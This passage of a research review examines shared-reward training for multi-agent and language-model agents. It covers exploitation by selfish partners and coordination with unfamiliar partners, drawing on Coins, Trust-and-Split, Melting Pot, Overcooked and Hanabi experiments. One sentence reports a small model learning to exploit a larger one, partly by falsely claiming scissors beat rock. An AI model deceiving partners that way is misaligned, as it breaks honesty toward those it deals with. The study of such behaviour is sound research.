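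Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a useful answer in *CoopEval*, which tests language models in social dilemmas with four additions: repeated play, reputations, contracts and mediators, which are third parties that choose moves for players who hand over the decision. All four change the game, but they meet two conditions. Players can still act as they would have in the original game, and the additions create no new utility, the measure of what players value.

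A contract can meet both conditions in the example matrix. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The contract only moves points from one player to the other, so the total in every cell is unchanged. Either player can refuse to sign, and then the original game applies.

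Shared reward fails the condition about new utility only because of the scale of the rewards. When both agents cooperate, the owners receive 4 points between them, but each agent gets a training reward of 4, which makes 8. Averaging the payoffs instead of adding them brings the total back to 4 and leaves the agents' behaviour unchanged. The averaged rewards are what the owners would get if they had a contract to split all their earnings equally. Without such a contract, the owners' payoffs stay as they were, so shared reward creates no utility for them and moves none between them.

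The condition about keeping the original options is harder to judge. The agents can still make every move, including defection, but they can't turn down the shared reward as a player can turn down a contract. For the owners, the answer depends on who trains the agents. If one designer trains them all, an owner who would prefer a selfish agent can't have one, and the condition fails. If each owner trains its own agent, the condition holds, but an owner can then choose to use a selfish agent.

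Besides the two conditions, Tewolde and colleagues assume that a player's utility covers everything the player cares about, an assumption they call fundamental to their games being actual dilemmas. Shared reward breaks this assumption. Unlike a contract, which changes what the players receive but not their goals, shared reward changes the agents' goals while their owners still receive the original game's payoffs.

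This version of the objection is better than the one about replaced payoffs because it allows for contracts, mediators and repeated play. It also identifies the unusual feature of shared reward, which is that the agents no longer pursue their own owners' interests. Whether that is a defect depends on what a solution should achieve.

### Four meanings of "solve"

Lerer and Peysakhovich are unusual in saying what they mean by solving a social dilemma. They take their standard from tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. An agent solves a dilemma, in their sense, if it cooperates with cooperators without letting defectors exploit it, does well when paired with its own kind, returns to cooperation after a mistake, and is simple enough that a partner can see that cooperating pays. Arguments about shared reward often turn on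 which of several such standards a writer has in mind. Four of them need to be kept apart:

- *A good outcome:* the owners receive more, in original payoffs, than they would if every agent were selfish.
- *A stable incentive:* no owner could get more, in original payoffs, by having its agent act differently while the others carried on as before.
- *Safety against defectors:* an owner loses little when its agent meets a selfish partner.
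- *Willing adoption:* each owner, considering its own interests, would agree to use the method.

Shared reward is meant to produce a good outcome directly. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma where 2R > T + S > 2P, it follows from the arithmetic that two agents that both maximise the sum will both cooperate, and each owner will get R instead of P. In other games, a good outcome has to be shown with evidence, because separate learners can settle on a poor equilibrium or become lazy, and a high total can leave some owners with less than they would have had from selfish agents.

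Shared reward makes cooperation stable under the training rewards, but not under the original payoffs. In the example matrix, an owner could still raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to an agent that defects. Lerer and Peysakhovich define a social dilemma as a game in which cooperative policies are not an equilibrium, so in every such game at least one owner could gain by departing from those policies, however well team-trained agents learn them.

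Repeating the game doesn't automatically fix this. Selfish players can keep each other cooperating by threatening to punish defection, but team-trained agents have little reason to learn such threats. Punishing a defector lowers that round's total in the example matrix from 3 to 2. It could still raise the total over the whole game if it changed the partner's later behaviour, but teammates who already cooperate don't need deterring. An owner who replaced one of them with a defector could therefore keep exploiting the others.

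Team training makes an agent less safe in the matrix game. Against a defector, it gets its owner 0, while a selfish agent would have got 1. In a game with many steps, the loss depends on what the agent has learned and how much harm a partner can do, so only tests against selfish partners can measure it.

Binmore considers this kind of safety essential in designing institutions, which should work even when "knaves" look for loopholes. One of Binmore's examples is tax collection. A survey found that the share of Americans who thought it acceptable to cheat on their taxes had risen from 11% to 17% in five years, and the head of the US tax service explained that honest taxpayers who see others cheating come to feel like "chumps". Binmore argues that if the service relied on goodwill and stopped auditing, public services would soon have too little money. Likewise, a group of agents that does well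 only while everyone is generous may not do well for long if others can join it.

Whether owners would willingly adopt a shared reward depends on what each owner expects the others to do, whether it can check what they have done, and how the gains are divided. Their willingness can't be inferred from the training reward. Tewolde and colleagues raise this problem for prompting or training language models to be more cooperative, which relies on willing users or model providers. They instead looked for arrangements that would work among entirely selfish players.

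The four standards lead to different verdicts only when the agents have different owners. If one company owns every robot in a warehouse and scores each robot separately, the conflict between the robots comes from the company's own scoring. The company receives the total whichever robot earns it, so it gains nothing when one robot exploits another, and it can change the scores without anyone else's consent. With no outsiders in the warehouse, a good outcome is all the company needs from shared reward.

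## What happens when team-trained agents meet selfish ones?

In the example matrix, a team-trained agent cooperates even when the other player is certain to defect, because their combined payoff is 3 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects. Its owner therefore gets 0 instead of 1. More training on the same reward, even against defectors, would only make the agent more likely to cooperate.

This happens exactly when T + S > 2P, that is, when the defector gains more than the owner loses. The size of the loss doesn't matter, so an agent that maximises the total would give up 100 of its owner's points so that a stranger could gain 101. The condition fails in the earlier variant with S = −2. There, an agent that knew its partner would defect would also defect, and its owner would lose nothing.

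An agent can also lose to a defector because it has never met one. Team-trained agents usually practise with one another, and once they have all learned to cooperate, training hardly affects how they would respond to a partner that takes resources for itself. In a game with many steps, such an agent may give way even where resisting would raise the total reward. Practice against selfish partners could correct this, but not the losses an agent accepts in order to maximise the total reward. Experiments measure both kinds of loss together, although some of the scores can be used to separate them roughly.

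### The tournament in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran an early test of this kind, using Coins and their modified Pong. They paired four kinds of agent and ran 1,000 games for each pairing. The first agent was team-trained and the second was selfish. The third, their conditional agent, estimates how much its partner has gained by playing uncooperatively and responds with a period of selfish play. The fourth, Grim, becomes permanently selfish the first time its partner makes a move that Grim's cooperative policy would not have made.

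Write *S(X, Y)* for the average score of agent *X* when it plays against agent *Y*, with *C* for the team-trained agent and *D* for the selfish one. The tournament used three measures:

- **SelfMatch** is *S(X, X)*, the score of an agent paired with its own kind.
- **Safety** is *S(X, D) − S(D, D)*, the agent's score against a selfish partner minus what a selfish agent would have scored in its place. A negative number is a loss from being exploited.
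- **IncentC** is *S(C, X) − S(D, X)*, the amount a partner gains by cooperating with the agent instead of playing selfishly. If it is negative, selfishness pays.

| Agent | Coins: SelfMatch | Coins: Safety | Coins: IncentC | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-trained | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| Conditional | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
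| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

Team-trained agents did best with their own kind in both games and were the least safe. The scores behind these measures also show whether the condition T + S > 2P holds when "cooperate" and "defect" stand for whole learned policies:

| | Coins | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent against a team-trained one (T) | 109 | 13 |
| Two team-trained agents, each (R) | 68 | −1 |
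| Two selfish agents, each (P) | 2 | −7 |
| Team-trained agent against a selfish one (S) | −56 | −26 |
| T + S | 53 | −13 |
| 2P | 4 | −14 |

In Coins, an owner who uses the team-trained agent instead of a selfish one against a selfish partner scores 58 points less, while the partner scores 107 more. The total is therefore 49 points higher than if both agents were selfish. In Pong the two totals differ by only one point, which could be due to rounding, so shared reward gives a player almost no reason to let its partner win. The team-trained player more likely loses because it lacks practice against selfish opponents, having learned to hit the ball gently back and forth with a partner who did the same.

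Lack of practice may explain part of the loss in Coins too. A team-trained agent collects only its own colour, and its score falls from 68 points to −56 because the selfish partner reaches some of its coins first. Each lost coin lowers its score by 3 points, the 1 it would have earned plus a penalty of 2, so it must have lost about 41 of its 68 coins. The partner's score fits this estimate, since its own 68 coins plus 41 of the other colour make 109.

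If the same number of coins appeared when two selfish agents met, each lost about 33 of its own coins and took about 33 of the other's. On these figures, about 25 points of the 58-point gap in Safety come from the selfish agent keeping more of its own coins, and about 33 come from it taking its partner's. A total-maximiser would also try to gain the 25 points, because the total rises by 1 when it collects its own coin and falls by 1 when the partner takes it. Practice against agents that take its coins could teach it to reach them faster. But it would still leave the partner's coins alone, because taking them lowers the total, and its owner would miss the other 33 points.

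The conditional agent gave up little of the benefit of cooperation in Coins and lost much less to selfish partners. A partner earned 65 by cooperating with it and 32 by playing selfishly. Its results in Pong are less clear, because the summary table gives it a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5, but the scores for the individual pairings imply −4 and 0. Grim treats any difference in moves as a defection, and two cooperative players rarely choose identical moves, so it behaved almost exactly like a selfish agent.

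Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired a new selfish learner with a fixed-policy partner in Coins. The learner discovered how to exploit a team-trained partner, but it came to cooperate with the conditional agent, and both then earned more than two selfish agents do. Deploying a team-trained agent among agents that are still learning may therefore make those agents more selfish.

### When giving way costs little

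An agent may get less than its selfish partner and still get as much as a selfish agent would have in its place. Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained agents to negotiate which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause adds or subtracts points for each side, and the best possible score is 1. Selfish agents received their own score as reward. "Prosocial" agents received theirs only if both sides gained from the deal and no other deal would have helped one side without hurting the other, and a penalty otherwise. This is milder than shared reward because the other side's points never count directly.

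When selfish and prosocial agents from different training runs played each other, the selfish agent scored higher every time, by as much as 0.75 to 0.44. But two selfish agents from different runs reached agreement only 59% of the time and averaged 0.42 and 0.48. Prosocial agents scored between 0.44 and 0.50 against unfamiliar selfish ones, so they lost little or nothing by giving way. The game is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the worst result comes when neither side yields.

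Sunder and colleagues found a similar pattern when 38 people negotiated with the agents. Prosocial agents averaged 0.57 to 0.58 and selfish ones 0.58 to 0.61. The selfish agents won better terms but reached agreement in only 72% to 74% of negotiations, compared with 87% to 93% for the prosocial agents.

### Language models splitting coins

Piche and colleagues tested language models trained on summed rewards in Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Both players see the hands and claims before the next round.

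The players earn the highest total when they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take all ten. That player gets 100 points for the round and the other gets none, but each player is in that position half the time, so each averages 50. If both players always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points half the time and 5 the other half, for an average of 27.5.

Three versions of a model from the Qwen family played each other. One trained on the sum of both players' rewards and another on its own reward. The third used Advantage Alignment, a method meant to produce reciprocity. Each score is the row agent's average per round, over eight training runs and 256 games per run:

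| Agent | Against team-trained | Against selfish | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team-trained | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Selfish | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Team-trained agents scored close to the maximum with one another but only 17.5 points against selfish agents, 10 points less than a selfish agent would have earned. The selfish agents scored 50.6 points against a team-trained partner, only slightly more than the 49.9 they could have earned by cooperating with it.

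A team-trained agent that had fully learned its objective would have lost much less. Against a partner that always claims ten coins, the total is highest if the agent claims all ten when it has the winning hand and none when it doesn't. Its owner would then average 25, only 2.5 below the selfish agent's 27.5. The other 7.5 points of the loss came from behaviour that also reduced the total. If the selfish agents always claimed everything, the scores imply that the team-trained agents got only about 3.5 of the ten coins when they held the winning hand, when claiming all ten would have got them five. They may have claimed too little because they had practised only with partners who left them the coins in those rounds, or because unfamiliar messages misled them.

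Piche and colleagues accurately describe these agents as "easily exploited", but the summed reward explains only about a quarter of the loss in this game. Training on the same reward with a wider range of partners might remove most of the rest, though it would remove none of the loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix.

The loss could also have been larger. The selfish agents had trained against other selfish agents, so they had no practice at exploiting team-trained ones. A partner that got every coin in every round would average 55 and leave the team-trained agent with nothing. Piche and colleagues show how a learner can find such weaknesses. They trained a small selfish model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model with a fixed policy and low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat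 rock. A learner trained in the same way against the Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate.

Advantage Alignment protected its owner well against selfish partners, earning only 1.3 points less than a selfish agent did. It appears to have taken some advantage of team-trained partners, earning 44.9 to their 37.1, but these averages may mislead because two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. If those two runs scored like ordinary selfish agents, the other six earned about 43 against team-trained partners, who earned about 44.

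In another game, Piche and colleagues used players that follow fixed rules in place of team-trained agents. Two players divide hats, books and balls, and both can see what each item is worth to each player. A cooperator claims everything it values more, nothing that its partner values more, and half of anything they value equally. Against a greedy partner, which always claims everything, the cooperator averaged 68.3 points to the partner's 141.7, while two greedy players got 82.5 each. Part of the cooperator's loss comes from the items they value equally, because the greedy partner gets two-thirds of them. Their combined score is the same however they divide those items, so shared reward would give an agent no reason to claim more of them.

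### A few free-riders in a larger group

All these tests pair one agent with one partner, so they leave out a common case, where a few selfish agents join many cooperative ones. Eccles and colleagues' complaint was about free-riding in whole societies of agents, but they offered no experiment to support it.

In a group, an owner's loss depends on the comparison. Take the earlier public goods game, with four players and a multiplier of 1.6:

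| Team-trained contributors | Each contributor's owner gets | Each free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | – |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

With one free-rider, the contributors' owners still get more than the 1 each would have in an entirely selfish group. With two, they get less. With a multiplier of *k*, contributors do better than an all-selfish group as long as more than 1/*k* of the members contribute. But each contributor's owner would have got 0.6 more by using a selfish agent if the others had not changed theirs. When there is only one partner and it is selfish, switching to a selfish agent makes the whole group selfish, so the two comparisons are the same and Safety needs only one number.

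Welfare in groups of conditional cooperators can collapse when there are too many free-riders. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three language models to write selfish or group-minded strategies for group dilemmas, then mixed the strategies in groups of 4 to 256. These agents followed prompts and had no training on shared reward. In a public goods game with a multiplier of 2, welfare in groups using strategies by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini collapsed when the share of group-minded strategies fell to around 40%.

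The group-minded strategies mostly stopped contributing when too few others did, which protected their own payoffs but reduced the total. If they had contributed unconditionally, the total would have fallen in a straight line instead of collapsing, because each contributor who becomes a free-rider in this game lowers it by the same amount. Strategies by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept welfare fairly high even when all of them had selfish instructions, because many still contributed. But in a game about a shared natural resource, groups of 64 using only Gemini's group-minded strategies reached just half of the possible welfare.

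*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) describes an experiment by Hughes and colleagues in which groups of five agents played the river-cleaning game Cleanup. They prevented some agents from cleaning and gave the rest a small reward for the group's results on top of their own reward. Fully cooperative groups did better than groups in which nobody cleaned, but a lone defector among four cooperators earned more than a member of a fully cooperative group. Because the agents shared only a little of their reward, the experiment is clearer evidence of the temptation to free-ride than of how agents trained entirely on team reward would cope with selfish ones.

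Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, tested agents trained on an equally shared reward. Their test suite, Melting Pot, puts trained agents into familiar games with unfamiliar players and counts only the trained agents' own points. In one test, six trained agents meet two habitual defectors in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where players move around and can avoid one another. Two other tests take place in an apple orchard, one with fourteen trained agents and two players who overharvest, the other with ten trained agents and six overharvesters.

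Across the suite, team-trained agents did worse than selfish agents using the same learning algorithms. In Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, where players want to make the same choice but disagree about which, two of the three algorithms scored about as well in training with shared reward as without it. With unfamiliar players, the team-trained agents' scores fell closer to those of random play. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that the agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. That fits a Stag Hunt test in which one agent joins seven players who refuse to hunt stag. It fits Bach or Stravinsky less well, because the strangers there only insist on one composer. In both games, the agents may have failed to notice and adjust to what others were doing.

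The strangers generally benefited. In the tests where they made up at least half of the group, they earned more on average alongside team-trained agents than alongside selfish ones.

Cleanup was the main exception to the poor results. Only agents trained on shared reward learned to play it significantly better than random. An owner can do better with a team-trained agent where selfish agents earn almost nothing, even if free-riders take part of the harvest.

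One Cleanup test puts four trained agents with three players who only eat. Leibo and colleagues warn that a group will probably do badly in this test if it relies on particular members to clean. Each of the four is drawn at random from the seven agents that trained together. If only two of those seven had learned to clean, about 26% of the groups of four would have no cleaner.

The four team-trained agents can limit their losses without punishing anyone. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the later version of the suite, recommends that they all clean at once, so that apples grow faster than the three free-riders can eat them and some remain when the cleaners return. Shared reward encourages only part of this strategy. It rewards agents for making apples grow, but if it sums the rewards of all seven players, an apple adds the same amount whether a cleaner or a free-rider eats it.

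## Can team-trained agents work with unfamiliar partners who mean well?

Team-trained agents often do badly with a new partner even when that partner wants the same outcome, because the two have learned incompatible ways of doing the same job. Neither side gains from this failure, so it isn't exploitation. Du and colleagues treat this weakness and vulnerability to exploitation as part of one problem, cooperation with novel partners, but they separate strangers who share the agent's goal from strangers who may not. The usual test for either weakness is *cross-play*, in which agents play with partners they didn't train with.

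### Two codes for one message

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees an animal, and Bob has to say whether it is a cat or a dog. They share a reward of 10 points if Bob is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too. Either player can end the game early and receive a point or less.

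Suppose two teams train separately. In one, a lit lamp comes to mean "cat", and in the other it comes to mean "dog". Each team scores 10 every time. If the teams swap Bobs, both new pairs lose 10 every time, although all four players want Bob to be right.

At the start of training, the light means nothing. But if Alice happens to switch it on slightly more often for cats, Bob does slightly better by guessing "cat" when it is on. Alice then does better by switching it on for cats even more often. A different accident at the start would have led to the opposite code. Both codes earn the maximum reward, so further training gives a team no reason to change.

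If half of all teams learn each code, players from different teams average 0 points together. Alice could guarantee them 5 by removing the wall. If the partner uses the same code with probability *q*, signalling earns an average of 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10, so it beats removing the wall only when *q* is above ¾. In self-play, *q* ends up at 1, so agents have no reason to learn the safer option.

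*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes this failure in Tiny Hanabi, a miniature card game. Players learned incompatible signals across thirty self-play runs with different random starting points, and players from runs with different signals failed to coordinate with each other.

Agents struggle with unfamiliar partners because they trained together, whether or not they shared rewards. In one game in the 2021 Melting Pot suite, two players score when they meet only if they have collected the same colour, and no colour is better than another. Groups trained on individual rewards averaged 4.1 to 4.5 points in training. When Leibo and colleagues placed one of these agents among seven strangers who all favoured a single colour, it scored between 0.9 and 2.7. Team-trained agents scored 3.0 to 4.2 in training but only 0.4 to 1.1 among the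 strangers. An agent trained directly on the test scored at least 3.2, so the others could have done much better by adjusting to the strangers' colour.

### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this problem with human partners. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup on a dish. Each soup earns both players 20 points, so their interests don't conflict.

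Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at Go, but Carroll and colleagues explain why that success might not carry over to cooperative games. A partner who unexpectedly departs from the best play makes both players lose points, whereas an opponent who does so in a competitive game usually helps the agent.

Carroll and colleagues trained agents separately for each of five kitchens. Some agents trained through self-play, some in a population of similar agents, and some with a human model, a neural network that imitated moves from recorded games between people. They then paired all the agents with a second human model, built from different recordings.

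The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the human model they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. Agents that had trained with a human model did much better. In a study with 60 people, they beat both the self-play and imitation agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two.

The failures came from ordinary habits. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they waited there for soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. In another, they would go around the counter in only one direction and kept colliding with their partner until the person gave way. Real people learned to work around these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller with them than with the human model.

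### Other-Play and Hanabi

One remedy is to stop agents from learning arbitrary codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Teams trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, which earns 1 point in training but an average of 0.11 with a partner from another team. Two strangers who reason carefully should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

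Other-Play makes agents learn this by relabelling whatever is interchangeable. In each training game, the algorithm shuffles the nine equal levers differently for each player, so the pair can't agree on "the third one". The odd lever keeps its identity under every shuffle. Formally, where self-play maximises the expected return *J*(π¹, π²) of two policies trained together, Other-Play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

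where Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged and φ is one of them, drawn at random.

Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or number. A hint can also carry a private meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of saying "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. Other-Play shuffles the colours separately for each player, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working.

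They trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods added a side task, in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are playable:

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

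The scores in the first column are almost identical, so a designer who looked only at training results would not foresee the failures in the second. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second".

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so how well agents from one training recipe play together is a poor guide to how well they play with people. Even the Other-Play agent scored far less with people than with agents trained the same way.

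Other-Play removes only the codes that depend on the symmetries its designer has listed. One agent trained with it used *every* colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which shuffling the colours can't prevent. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoid the need for a list by training a series of agents, each of which learns to respond to the one before it. The first acts at random, so the second can rely only on what a hint literally reveals. Hu and colleagues had tried this idea without success, but Cui and colleagues made it competitive by training all the agents at the same time.

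### Cooperative strangers in Melting Pot

Hanabi and Overcooked have a common reward from the start. Melting Pot includes social dilemmas, so it shows what happens when a designer has added the rewards up. In its eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, players gather "cooperate" or "defect" tokens and then confront one another. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms alongside strangers who almost always cooperate. The scores are averages for the trained agents only:

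| Algorithm and training reward | No strangers | 2 of 8 are strangers | 7 of 8 are strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, shared | 20.0 | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| A3C, selfish | 7.1 | 10.7 | 30.9 |
| OPRE, shared | 22.8 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| OPRE, selfish | 7.1 | 10.8 | 28.2 |
| V-MPO, shared | 18.6 | 13.8 | 6.0 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 7.3 | 10.8 | 21.3 |

The selfish agents' scores rise with the number of strangers because there are more cooperators to exploit. The team-trained agents' scores fall, and defection can't explain much of the drop because the strangers cooperate too. The team-trained agents may do worse because they had come to depend on how their teammates moved around, gathered tokens and started encounters.

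Stag Hunt gives clearer evidence because an agent there gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator. When one team-trained agent joined seven strangers who mostly hunted stag, it scored between 16.4 and 20.9, depending on the algorithm. Selfishly trained agents scored between 29.8 and 34.2, and an agent trained directly on the test scored 65.9. Exploitation by defectors can't explain the team-trained agents' low scores here, though Leibo and colleagues explain such results that way.

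In Commons Harvest: Partnership, pairs of players can guard a walled orchard with two entrances. Team-trained groups using OPRE and V-MPO did about twice as well in training as selfish groups. They kept most of that advantage when two hostile strangers joined fourteen of them, scoring 39.1 and 49.5 against the selfish agents' 22.9 and 24.8. But when four of them joined twelve strangers trained to be good partners, they scored only 3.6 and 4.6, against the selfish agents' 17.5 and 35.1. The team-trained agents therefore did worse when outnumbered by good partners than when they met a few hostile strangers. Some of this loss may come from the team-trained agents giving way, since the good partners guard their orchards against anyone outside, and a shared reward gives an agent little reason to compete for a place.

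In Cleanup, the division into cleaners and eaters is a convention. Team-trained groups averaged 36.9, 72.8 and 188.6 points per agent in training, but when Leibo and colleagues filled every place with copies of a single agent, the averages fell to 20.9, 16.7 and 13.5. An agent that has learned to eat while others clean does poorly when all its partners have learned the same.

In the tests for *Melting Pot 2.0*, team-trained agents again did worse overall, but they did best in Cleanup, in two of the apple-harvesting games, and in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. The Stag Hunt result reverses the earlier one, after changes to both the learning algorithms and the tests, so shared reward doesn't inevitably make agents fail with strangers in that game. In kitchens modelled on Overcooked, no method produced agents that coped with strangers. In one test, an agent that moved at random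 did better than all the trained ones because it stayed out of its competent partners' way.

### Groups with mixed preferences

Fixed roles might be less of a problem if agents trained in more varied company. McKee and colleagues tested this in 2020 by varying how much the agents in a population cared about others. They described each agent's preference as an angle. An agent at 0° wants all the reward for itself, one at 45° wants an even balance with the others' average, and one at 90° wants all of it to go to others. The training reward was

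$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta_i - \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)\right|$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of the others' rewards, $\theta_i$ is the preferred angle and *w* sets the size of the penalty for missing it.

In each of two games, McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations, with every agent at 0°, 45° or 90°, and 80 mixed ones, with average angles from 15° to 75°. They compared the median agent's score, which stays low if a few specialists collect everything. In the apple-harvesting game HarvestPatch, this score averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. They conclude that agents in mixed populations learn more general policies, which work in many groups instead of depending on one role.

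The scores support this only indirectly, because the agents played with members of their own population rather than with strangers. The comparison also mixes the effect of variety with that of the average preference. Where the averages match, at 45°, variety raised the total reward in Cleanup only from 1.1 to 6.3. Variety seems to have made strong altruism work better without being a substitute for it.

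### More partners and more kitchens

Researchers have tested agents trained with varied partners by pairing them with real strangers in purely cooperative games. A common training method, fictitious co-play, trains several self-play teams from different starting points and saves copies of them at early, middle and late stages. A new agent then practises with all the copies. In Cat & Dog, if the pool of partners used both codes equally, *q* would be ½ and the new agent would learn to remove the wall.

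The method works only if the pool contains partners with habits similar to the eventual partner's. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a cooking game in which tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup. Agents that maximise the game's reward all make onion soup, so the pool contains no agents that make tomato soup. When a person who dislikes onions started making tomato soup, the trained agent spoiled the plan.

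*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a method that builds a pool of deliberately different conventions. In a study with 25 people, the CoMeDi agent was the only one of four agents to beat people's average score with an expert human partner in one Overcooked kitchen. The convention from ordinary self-play best matched people's behaviour in about half of the situations where conventions differed, so the agent needed the others too.

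Another approach, which Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019, is to train one agent on many kitchens so that it can't rely on habits that suit only one. Jha and colleagues later found that this helps even with plain self-play. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied both partners and kitchens. They trained a pool of partners across randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that pool, also across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner.

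In a study with 73 people, this agent earned more in two kitchens than five earlier methods, including fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and the method of Jha and colleagues. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of those five methods had trained in both. Participants also rated it the most adaptable. In a separate game where two agents have to meet at the same goal, training on varied maps alone earned about half as much as the combined method when both the map and the partner were new. This suggests that varied surroundings don't always stop a team from forming habits that outsiders don't know.

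An agent can also learn about its partner during play, an approach called ad hoc teamwork. Du and colleagues describe agents that learn a policy for each of several types of teammate, then classify a new teammate from its actions. In ten rounds of Cat & Dog, if Bob corrected his code after the first mistake, he would average 90 points with an unfamiliar Alice, compared with 50 if she removed the wall every time. But if Alice changed her code after the same mistake, they would be mismatched again. One of them has to lead and the other follow, which the self-play cooks in Overcooked were bad at.

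### Language models

Language models can fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, even though they have all learned from human writing and could share its conventions. Hayler and colleagues gave models a description of Cat & Dog and told them to do well with unfamiliar partners. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on" for cat as the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code natural and guessed wrong. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed.

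More capable models didn't reliably do better. The small model Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whatever the animal was. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light for both animals, so the light gave its partner no information. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of nine small coordination games.

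Adding a set of general coordination principles to every model's prompt made the models consistently take the guaranteed 5 points in Cat & Dog and improved results in several other games. Developers would have to agree on the text in advance, but not on a code for each game.

### Which remedies also help against selfish partners?

Other-Play, k-level training and shared principles are ways of choosing among cooperative plans, so they help only when the partner is also trying to cooperate. An agent that uses them will still cooperate with a selfish partner.

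Practising with varied partners can help somewhat against selfish ones, if the pool includes them. The pools in the Overcooked experiments contain clumsy and half-trained partners, but none that gain at the agent's expense, because every partner receives the same reward. Adding selfish partners could correct only the losses that come from inexperience, as in Coins, because a team-trained agent still cooperates with a partner it recognises as selfish if that raises the total reward.

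Human partners can be friendly and selfish at once. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play Coins for money across three studies. Some of the agents had trained to prefer an even balance of rewards, which is milder than a shared reward, and had learned to leave their partner's coins alone. This habit doesn't rely on a convention that only training partners know, and people understood it. They rated these agents as warmer than selfish ones and preferred playing with them. But some people also took the agents' coins, including one participant who did so "because it was easy" and felt bad about it.

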